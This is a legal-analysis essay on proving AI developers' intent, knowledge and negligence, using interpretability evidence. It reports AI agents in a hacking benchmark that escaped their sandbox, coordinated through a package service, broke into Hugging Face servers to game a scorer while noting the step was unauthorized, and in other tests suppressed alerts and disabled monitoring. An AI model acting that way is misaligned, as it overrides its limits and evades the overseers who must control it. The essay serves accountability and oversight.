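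In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order does not change what prosecutors must prove, but a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy could. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Under that rule, a developer's own finding that its model was inclined to break out of tests could be central to the case, because the prosecutor would no longer need to prove that any human intended the access.

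Britain has the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and that it's unclear whether the Act covers someone who recklessly releases a dangerous system.

### Results foreseen as virtually certain

A prosecutor might rely on oblique intent, which covers a side effect that the defendant did not want but foresaw as virtually certain. In the standard example, from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, someone plants a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber does not want the passengers to die but knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. Under the English jury direction from *R v Woollin*, jurors may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury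 if they are sure that it was virtually certain to result and that the defendant appreciated this. The American equivalent is roughly the Model Penal Code's "knowingly," which the Third Circuit's model instructions include within "intentionally."

On that definition, a company that ran an agent knowing the agent was practically certain to enter outsiders' computers might have accessed them intentionally. This looks like the most promising way to bring a developer within the current CFAA, but no one has tried it. A court might reject this argument on the ground that access is an act by the defendant, not a result the defendant foresees, or that Congress wanted proof of a clearer intent to enter.

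It is also unclear whether the developer must be certain that a particular run will cause harm, or only that some run will. Suppose each run of an agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in a break-in, and a developer carries out a thousand independent runs. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. The developer can be practically certain that a break-in will happen, but can still expect each individual run to end without one. Criminal law does not readily treat this kind of certainty as intent. For example, car makers can predict that some people will be killed by their cars, but prosecutors do not charge them with murder.

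Developers might learn from interpretability which runs are dangerous, which a tally of past incidents could not show them. If researchers found an internal state that almost always preceded a break-in, and identified the conditions that produced it, somebody who then started a run under those conditions could no longer claim that the odds against a break-in were 200 to one.

### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

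A different approach is to define intent so that it applies to the program itself. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the computer scientist Hal Ashton takes the definitions in criminal law and restates them for any agent that can choose actions and predict their results. An agent directly intends a result *x* by doing *a* if it meets four conditions:

- it could have done something else
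- it can observe or infer *x*
- by its own estimate, *a* could foreseeably cause *x*
- it aims at *x*, or it had another option that it foresaw as less likely to cause *x*

An agent also directly intends any step that is necessary to reach a result it intends. It obliquely intends a side effect if it considers the side effect almost certain to follow from its action, or almost certain to follow if its plan succeeds. The second condition matters when the plan is unlikely to succeed. If the bomb on the plane works only with probability *p*, the chance that planting it will kill the passengers is also *p*, which may be low. But the chance that they die *if the bomb explodes* is close to 1, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Earlier formal models treated every side effect as unintended, which implied that the bomber did not intend to kill anyone. *Extending counterfactual accounts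 of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes a definition that corrects this in two of those models.

Under these definitions, an agent that breaks into a server to steal test answers directly intends the break-in, because it aims for a high score and has chosen the break-in as a necessary step towards it. If it also expects its method to knock the server offline, it obliquely intends the outage. Since the definitions depend on the agent's own estimates, interpretability findings would be the natural evidence. Ashton expected that anyone with access to the algorithm could easily observe those estimates. That may be true of a program that stores its predictions as labelled numbers, but researchers studying a language model have to infer them from activations.

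The main objection is that the definitions apply to the program, not the accused. The agent may meet all four conditions while everybody at the company believes the agent is working on a harmless exercise. Ashton accepts that an algorithm's intent may not amount to intent by its owner, but suggests that it could be useful evidence of the owner's state of mind. It could be if the owner had tested the agent against these conditions before the harm and seen the result. Ashton also hopes that courts could use the definitions to decide whether an owner was complicit, but acknowledges in the same article that someone can be an accomplice only to a crime, and that what an AI does by itself is not a crime.

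Applying the definitions directly to the developer would create a different problem, because it would turn almost every case of recklessness into one of purpose. An agent can satisfy the fourth condition without aiming at the result, just by having had a safer option. A developer who releases a model despite a small, foreseen risk of hacking could always have withheld it, and so would "directly intend" any hacking that followed. Ashton argues that courts already infer aims from choices in this way, and gives the example of somebody who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. The inference is fair there because the shooter has hardly any other reason to fire, but developers have many other reasons to release a model.

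The legal philosopher Antony Duff's test is more useful for human defendants. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) quotes it while considering whether a program that learns by trial and error, without planning ahead, can intend anything. Under Duff's test, a person intends an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. The staff who ran the evaluation would not have considered it a failure if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside the test environment, so the staff did not intend the break-in, although the agents may have.

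### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how software can be evidence of human purpose. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device," software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

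In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It admitted that its staff had designed the software after realising that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the American limits and sell well. When hardware in some cars later failed, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, and they refined the software to recognise tests more accurately. The deception was plainly intended on Duff's test, because software that failed to recognise the test would have been useless to the people who wrote it. Even in this case, prosecutors could not tell from the software who was guilty. They also needed documents and the cooperation of insiders such as the engineer James Liang, who had pleaded guilty in 2016.

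An AI model may also represent the idea "this is a test," and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for such representations. Finding one doesn't support the same inference about people as finding a defeat device in a car. Volkswagen's engineers had no honest reason to make pollution controls depend on whether a test was under way. But a model trained to predict text learns from many documents about exams, audits and benchmarks, and it may learn to recognise artificial situations without anyone wanting it to.

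A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Researchers can check this by steering, which here means suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If the model behaves just as well, it is unlike the Volkswagen cars that lowered their emissions when they detected a test. If it starts to misbehave, the representation was affecting its conduct, as test detection did in the cars, and a regulator might reasonably stop trusting its test results. That still would not show that anybody at the company had wanted the model to cheat.

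Other evidence could restore the inference, most directly the training targets, which are the answers a developer trains a model to give. Suppose staff had assembled examples in which the model refused dangerous requests that looked like a regulator's test but complied with the same requests from ordinary users. Those examples would be the same kind of evidence as Volkswagen's source code, and an interpretability finding would then help to prove that the training had succeeded.

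Reward design is usually more ambiguous evidence of purpose. A developer that rewards a model for high scores on a safety test may only want a safer model, and the model may learn to recognise the test as a shortcut. The inference of purpose is stronger if the developer knew about the shortcut and adjusted the reward to preserve it, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they refined their software. Messages between staff can rule out the innocent explanation. An email in which an employee wrote that the model needs to behave only while the regulator is watching would be evidence of purpose and would identify a person who had it.

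Releasing a model after a warning supports a lower grade of fault. If a safety team reports that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and an executive releases it anyway and tells the regulator nothing, the executive has decided to expose the public to behaviour they did not choose. That is most naturally recklessness, though it could be knowledge if the report showed that harm was practically certain. If the executive then presented the test results to the regulator as a fair picture of the model, a prosecutor might also prove intent to deceive, because that statement would be the executive's own.

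## Proving what a company knew

A claimant can use an interpretability finding against a company without asking a court to decide whether a model has a mind. If researchers report in March that an agent's activations represent the boundary of its test environment as an obstacle to get around, and the agent breaks out in June, the March report tends to show that the company had a warning. The report can show this even if later work proves the finding wrong, because the question is what its readers had reason to believe at the time.

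The report's weight as evidence depends on what happened to it inside the company. The claimant would need to show who read it and when, how confident the researchers were in it, whether it reached anyone with the power to stop the agent, and what that person then did. Minutes of a meeting at which executives discussed the finding and decided to carry on are very strong evidence that the company knew of a danger, while a tentative note in one researcher's files is weak evidence.

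Sometimes no person reads the warning. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If no employee opens an automated monitor's alert, the company has a record of the danger, but a claimant may be unable to name anyone who knew about it.

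A later human decision can be evidence that someone at the company knew about an automated flag. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI for an anonymous plaintiff, alleges that the company's safety system deactivated a user's account and that staff then restored it. Whoever restored the account presumably knew that the system had flagged it. A claimant could make the same argument about an employee who cleared a model for release after a probe had flagged it.

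### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI has published an unusually full record of how warnings were passed on, or not, within the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to try to turn each of 898 software flaws into a working attack. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

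Agents stuck on these tasks began to cheat. They could all download software from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted, and they discovered that they could also use it to leave one another messages and fetch pages from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws, to run their own code on 41 of the company's servers.

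Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues, of the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already reconstructed the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Some knew they were going beyond what was allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a chain of thought in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal of finding a solution.

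Several groups of OpenAI staff had seen part of the problem before the attack began, as the technical report's chronology shows:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used Artifactory to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
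| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access | The leaders handling the incident did not appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered |
| 7 July | Staff restarted the cybersecurity tests | They had blocked the known way in and removed the exposed credentials |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | By OpenAI's account, nobody there knew |
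| 19–20 July | A new alert led to an investigation | Staff connected their own agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It already used automated monitors to read models' chains of thought, but mostly for internal coding work and not for research tests like this one. It estimates that the monitoring it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

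OpenAI now also pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In a future case, a claimant would probably find a log showing when the warning was sent, who received it and what that person decided. The company would then have a much harder time arguing that the warning never reached anyone who could act.

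The evidence in both investigations came from the agents' messages, actions and chains of thought, which staff could read without interpretability methods if they had a reason to look. A finding drawn from activations would raise the same questions about who saw it and what they did, but its meaning would be easier to dispute.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

In American law, the simplest way to prove what a company knew is to prove what one of its employees knew. Respondeat superior, the doctrine that *New York Central* extended to crimes, makes an employer liable for its employees' conduct on the job. A related rule of agency law generally treats the employer as knowing whatever an employee knows, if the fact is material to that employee's duties. If watching for escapes was part of the May team's job, OpenAI probably knew in May that agents had reached the internet, whether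 or not the team told anyone else. But the rule attributes to the company only what its employees actually understood, so if the team thought the episode was odd but harmless, it is hard to say that the company knew of a danger.

*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) goes further by adding together what different employees knew. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by handing over several cheques at once, each for less, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees," so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge when they divide work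 and should not escape liability by doing so.

OpenAI's chronology fits this doctrine well. One team knew that agents had reached the internet, the June responders knew that agents were using a message board to move through the network, and the July leaders knew that somebody had taken over the package service. These facts were much more alarming together than separately.

Many courts accept that a company can know a fact through the combined knowledge of its employees, but refuse to establish a guilty state of mind the same way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about whether a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a jury instruction on collective knowledge. Jurors might have found guilty knowledge by combining innocent pieces of information held by employees who had never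 spoken to each other. Even the First Circuit had looked for separate evidence that the Bank of New England broke the law wilfully, and found it in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

The highest court in Massachusetts took a similar view of recklessness in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010). A nursing home resident died after her wheelchair went down the front steps. She was supposed to wear a bracelet that set off an alarm at the door, but the order for it no longer appeared on her treatment sheet. Prosecutors wanted to combine the failings of several employees to convict the company of manslaughter. The court held that at least one employee must have had the required state of mind. Under that rule, the combined events at OpenAI in May, June and July might show that the company had notice, but a prosecutor alleging recklessness would still need to find one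 person who recognised the risk and disregarded it.

English criminal law traditionally required the knowledge to be held by someone much more senior. Under the identification doctrine, which the House of Lords applied in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a company has the state of mind of those who are its "directing mind and will." The manager of one supermarket did not qualify. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is also guilty of a listed economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business. The head of safety at an AI developer might count, though a researcher on the team would not. But the manager must personally commit the offence, so the Act does not help a prosecutor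 who can show only that different people each knew part of the facts.

Judges can attribute an employee's knowledge to a company more readily when a regulatory duty would otherwise be pointless. In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from New Zealand, considered whether a company knew that it held a large stake in another company when its investment manager knew but its board did not. Lord Hoffmann attributed the manager's knowledge to the company because the opposite rule would have rewarded boards for paying as little attention as possible. The same reasoning would apply to a law that requires AI developers to report dangerous findings, since if only the board's knowledge counted, a developer could best protect itself by keeping its safety team's results from the board.

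Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes finding a company's state of mind in the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps, rather than in the mind of an individual. Her theory, "systems intentionality," received support in the High Court of Australia's August 2024 decision in *Productivity Partners v ACCC*. A college offered online courses that students paid for with government loans, and it recruited through agents who had an incentive to sign up unsuitable people. Two safeguards caught many of these enrolments before the students incurred a debt. The college removed both to increase its revenue, and large numbers of people then owed money for courses they never took part in. The High Court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct.

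Justice Edelman drew on Bant's theory in a separate judgment, but the case did not depend on it. The statute already covered a "system of conduct," and there was ample evidence of what the managers knew about the risk.

Bant's theory would let a claimant ask what OpenAI's arrangements showed about its priorities. The company deliberately removed safeguards, ran the tests on a large scale, and had no reliable way to get the May team's observations to the people who restarted the tests in July. The parallel with the college is imperfect, because the college profited from the enrolments that the safeguards would have stopped, whereas OpenAI gained nothing from the break-in and said that it turned off the classifiers to measure what its models could do. Its system looks more like evidence that it was indifferent to a risk than that it wanted the result. An interpretability programme would fit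 well into such an argument, because a company that measures whether its models treat safeguards as obstacles, but has no procedure for acting on the findings, has chosen how much weight to give them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In August 2026, before OpenAI had released its technical report, fifteen state attorneys general argued that the company had been on notice. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) relies on press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. It directs OpenAI to preserve material about all staff who knew of these events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama followed with a subpoena.

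California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its security, and created a public nuisance. He argues that OpenAI could easily have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face because it knew the danger its models posed but ran them with poor supervision in a sandbox they could exploit. No ruling on these allegations was known as of early December 2026.

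Bonta pleads that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring the signs would suggest recklessness rather than the negligence, at most, suggested by missing them. The June responders noticed the message board and let the run continue, which is closer to ignoring. If OpenAI's account is right, the July leaders missed it. The state can plead both now and later use the company's internal messages to determine which applies to each group.

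The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The gap supports the claim that OpenAI misled people. But an incident helps show what OpenAI knew before July only if somebody at the company had learned of it by then, so the total means little without dates. Common Dreams, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and that company officials knew for weeks before it became public. A court would want to know exactly when those officials found out.

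The same problem of timing affects the state's use of OpenAI's research. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites two of the company's publications. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither publication can show what OpenAI knew in July, unless drafts or earlier results were circulating by then. They are still relevant to the injunction the state wants over future tests, because they can show what the company knows now.

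No other suit comes as close to using an interpretability finding. The state is treating a developer's safety research as an admission about its models, and it could do the same with a report about activations. But as of early December 2026, no known pleading cited a probe, a sparse autoencoder or any other reading of a model's internal state. The allegations about knowledge rest on incidents, alarms, public statements and what staff did. In June, the Florida Attorney General likewise based a suit over harm to ChatGPT users on warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI.

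What California must prove about a company's knowledge depends on the claim. Its Unfair Competition Law generally requires no proof of intent, but a judge must consider how wilful the misconduct was when setting the civil penalty, which can be up to $2,500 for each violation. A public nuisance claim may require proof of more. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court required actual knowledge of the hazard to hold paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, but allowed circumstantial evidence of that knowledge. It is an open question whether the same requirement applies to a company that tests a dangerous model rather than promoting a dangerous product.

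OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. His response has some force as an argument that the suit is unfair, but it may help the state on foreseeability, because OpenAI can hardly call a danger unforeseeable when every major lab has identified it.

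### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the suit as an attempt to stop the companies from developing AI models. The plaintiffs rely on what the industry's leaders have said about the technology as a whole, rather than on what one company knew about one test.

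The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* calls the most advanced models "black boxes" that their makers do not fully understand. It alleges that the companies know their models do not consistently act as intended and know of no reliable way to control them. As evidence, it quotes executives' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly." It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

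Public statements like these are easy to prove, and they come from people senior enough to satisfy almost any rule of corporate knowledge. But they are general. A court deciding whether a company knew of a specific danger, such as a particular model breaking out of its sandbox, would want more specific evidence than an executive's statement that AI might destroy civilisation. Securities filings also routinely list remote risks. Such statements give more support to the nonprofits' claim that the whole enterprise is unreasonably dangerous.

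An interpretability finding, by contrast, concerns one model, sometimes one episode, and perhaps only a few researchers know about it at first. It would also complicate the "black box" allegation that the developer built something it did not understand. A developer that could show a good understanding of its model's goals could answer that allegation, but it would have more trouble denying that it knew what the model was inclined to do.

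### The incentive not to look

If interpretability findings can prove that a company knew of a danger, companies may prefer not to have such findings. A developer with an interpretability team accumulates dated, signed warnings, many of which will turn out to be false alarms, while a competitor without a team has no such warnings for a claimant to find. Lawyers could advise researchers to run fewer tests or write vaguer reports. The public would lose most, because those tests may be the best chance of catching a dangerous goal before it does damage.

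There is some evidence that the worry already affects behaviour. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew their report on the intrusion might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents. This influenced their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. California's use of OpenAI's published research gives other developers a reason to publish less.

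The doctrine of wilful blindness treats a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as if they knew it. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company called Pentalpha bought one of SEB's deep fryers in Hong Kong, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. SEB had a US patent on the design, and Pentalpha was liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew that their sales were infringing. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough, provided the defendant subjectively believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The court added that consciously running a known risk is not enough.

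An executive who strongly suspects that a model is deceiving its evaluators, and cancels the audit that would settle the matter, fits both requirements. A company that never built an interpretability team probably fits neither. In between is the executive who has received one uncertain warning, and a little arithmetic shows how awkward that position is. Suppose one model in a hundred has a certain dangerous goal, and a probe flags 90 per cent of the models that have it and 5 per cent of those that do not. After one flag, the chance that the model has the goal is

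0.01 × 0.90 ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15 per cent.

If a second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also flags the model, the chance rises from 15 to about 77 per cent. An executive who forbids the second test is left with a 15 per cent chance, which few people would call a high probability. The executive may well be reckless, since 15 per cent is a lot for a serious danger, but would not count as knowing under *Global-Tech*. Wilful blindness is therefore weakest early on, when a company has the most to gain from not looking further.

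When a claimant can't prove what a company knew, constructive knowledge is often enough, because courts in negligence and product cases also ask what the company should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products and keep up with the science. Under that rule, a developer that declines to look is treated as knowing whatever a competent search would have found. This makes OpenAI's estimate that its present monitoring would have caught the agents a day early useful to a claimant. The company already had monitors of this kind in July but mostly used them elsewhere, though it has since improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

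The 2026 suits suggest that ignorance is already a poor defence in practice. The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories fault OpenAI for not knowing that its agents had escaped, and the nonprofits fault the whole industry for not understanding its models.

A company that did not look still has some advantage, even if a court finds that it had constructive knowledge. Constructive knowledge cannot prove a crime that requires actual knowledge, and it is not normally enough for punitive damages, which can far exceed ordinary compensation. In California, a claimant seeking punitive damages from a company for an employee's conduct must generally show, by clear and convincing evidence, that an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, for instance by authorising or ratifying malicious conduct. A report of a dangerous goal could supply that proof if it reached the chief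 executive, who then did nothing, but a company that did not look would have no such report. As long as few developers use interpretability routinely, a court may also find that a competent search would not have included it.

Legislators could remove more of the disincentive with a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies that look for problems and act on them. The US Environmental Protection Agency has had one for decades. It waives the punitive part of a civil penalty when a company discovers a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it, usually within 60 days, and meets several other conditions. Violations that caused serious harm do not qualify, and the agency can still take back any profit from the violation. A version for AI could protect a developer that reported a dangerous finding and held the model back until it had dealt with the problem.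 It should not protect a developer that reported the finding but released the model anyway, because that developer would be at fault for releasing the model despite what it knew.

The environmental policy binds only the agency, so victims can still sue. A safe harbour that also stopped victims from using the findings would encourage more testing, but it could deprive them of their best proof that the company knew. It would also be difficult to decide what a developer must report. A chemical leak is usually easy to recognise, but a probe that flags 5 per cent of harmless models will regularly raise false alarms. A developer that had to report them all could bury a real one among them.

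## Proving negligence or a defective design

Negligence and product liability claims are easier for claimants to prove than claims that require intent, because they depend on foreseeable risks and available precautions, not on what anybody wanted or knew. Interpretability researchers can give useful evidence about those risks and precautions without deciding whether a model has intentions.

### Duty, breach, causation and harm

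A negligence claim has four elements. The first is duty, which means the law must have required the defendant to take care to protect people in the claimant's position. In many American states, anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others owes such a duty. General knowledge about AI will often be enough to establish this duty, so a claimant will rarely need an interpretability finding about the specific model.

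An interpretability finding could matter more when the danger came from a particular user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned. If researchers found that ChatGPT's activations had represented the user as planning an attack, that argument would be weaker, because a monitor that read those activations might have raised an alarm. But the judge would still have to decide whether the law requires a company to watch its users that closely, which is a question of policy.

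The second element is breach. A finding that predates the harm helps show how large the risk was, and therefore how much care was reasonable.

The third element, causation, requires proof in a chatbot case that the flaw caused the model's words and that those words caused the injury. Steering can test the first link. Researchers replay the logged conversation many times, suppress the suspect representation in half of the runs, and compare the replies. If the model gives the harmful reply in 80 of 100 ordinary runs but only 5 of 100 altered ones, the representation very probably contributed to it. Steering cannot test the second link, which depends on evidence about the person who read the words. This limit is serious because *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the outcome of negligence claims over chatbots will depend on causation.

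The fourth element is harm, such as an injury or a death, and here a finding about the model adds nothing.

### The Hand formula, before and after a warning

American lawyers often analyse breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking precautions (*B*), the probability of an accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B < P × L*.

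Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent. One in a hundred such agents has a dangerous goal, and an agent with that goal has a 50 per cent chance of causing a $100 million loss. Retraining the agent would remove the goal and cost $3 million. Before any test, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.50 × $100 million, or $500,000. This is less than the cost of retraining, so the company can reasonably release the agent as it is.

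The company then runs the probe from the earlier wilful blindness example. The probe flags 90 per cent of models that have the goal and 5 per cent of those that do not.

| Result | Chance of the dangerous goal | Expected loss (*P × L*) | Cost of retraining (*B*) | Is release without retraining negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1% | $500,000 | $3 million | No |
| Probe flags the agent | 15.4% | $7.7 million | $3 million | Yes |
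| Probe does not flag it | 0.1% | $53,000 | $3 million | No |

An agent that a test has flagged is still probably harmless, but the company must retrain it or take some other precaution. The same 15 per cent chance that the agent is harmful was too low to count as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness. A finding can therefore be far too weak to prove what a company knew and still be strong enough to prove that it was careless. A test that flags nothing helps the defendant, because it makes the decision to release the agent look more reasonable than it would have with no test.

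If retraining removed only 30 per cent of the risk, it would prevent an expected loss of $2.3 million, which would not justify spending $3 million. A claimant therefore needs evidence of both the danger and how much the precaution would have reduced it. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, because judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and nobody knows the true probabilities. But the formula shows what kind of evidence matters, and a developer's internal risk estimates may provide some of the figures.

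### Failing to run the test

On the same numbers, the probe would flag about 5.85 per cent of agents. Each time it did, the company would spend $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $7.7 million, a net saving of $4.7 million. The average saving per agent tested would therefore be 5.85 per cent of $4.7 million, or about $275,000. On these assumptions, a company would be negligent not to run the probe if it cost less than that per agent.

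A developer would first answer that hardly anybody in the industry runs such tests. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices.

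Industry custom was mixed in 2026. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude models before release, while OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion describes monitors that read chains of thought rather than activations. No known American statute required developers to examine activations. A claimant would therefore have to rely on the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*. The comparison is imperfect because a radio that picks up a storm warning is easy to understand, whereas interpretability methods make mistakes that even their designers find hard to predict.

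The claimant would also have to prove that the missing test would have made a difference. An expert could take a method that existed at the time, run it on a saved copy of the model, and report that it detects the fault. The developer could reply that the expert knew what to look for, whereas its own staff would have had to choose from thousands of possible dangers before release and might never have built the right probe. This reply is weaker if the danger was obvious for that product, such as a companion chatbot encouraging self-harm.

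Only someone with access to a model's activations can be at fault for not reading them. A business that rents a model over the internet normally sees just the text it returns. The argument therefore applies mainly to developers and to deployers that run open models on their own computers.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that the usual legal approach to foreseeability suits AI badly. Courts expect a reasonable person to foresee the likely results of an action, relying on common sense about how people behave. But AI systems often behave unlike people in ways that are hard to anticipate. Their developers could learn to predict more of this behaviour, but have little incentive to try. Rane would make liability depend on how responsibly each party acted on what it knew about the system's tendencies.

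Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour. The grounds for rebutting the proposed presumptions include published analyses of everything the model tends to do, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that others can check. This would make it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have known, since a court would first consider what it had done to find out. It would also protect users from the common defence that they should have stepped in. Rane cites litigation over Tesla's Autopilot in which the company made this argument and did not persuade the jury.

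Another of Rane's presumptions, that nobody should use AI where its decisions carry a significant possibility of harm to humans, goes too far because it would count against a medical system that made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors do. Existing law already partly addresses the problem, since a defendant normally has to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. But it is hard to decide how general the description of the harm may be. "AI agents do unexpected things" would make almost any accident foreseeable, while a finding that an agent represents its safeguards as obstacles describes a much more definite danger.

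### Two tests of a defective design

Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a product's design is defective only if a reasonable alternative design existed and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe." Courts compare the two designs by weighing safety against cost, usefulness and other effects. This comparison resembles the Hand formula, but the court judges the product rather than its makers' conduct.

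Under the older consumer-expectations test, from the *Restatement (Second)*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court kept this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). In California, a claimant can use either this test or a comparison of the design's risks and benefits under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). If the claimant chooses the comparison and proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

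Interpretability findings are of little use for showing that a model fell short of consumer expectations, because ordinary users have no expectations about activations and California generally bars experts from telling jurors what ordinary consumers expect. The findings could be much more useful for proving that a safer alternative design was available. If a steering experiment suppresses a representation and the harmful behaviour stops, the result is evidence that the representation contributed to that behaviour, and the altered model is a candidate for the safer design. The claimant would then have to show that the altered model still works well enough to be worth using.

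### Removing race and gender from hiring models

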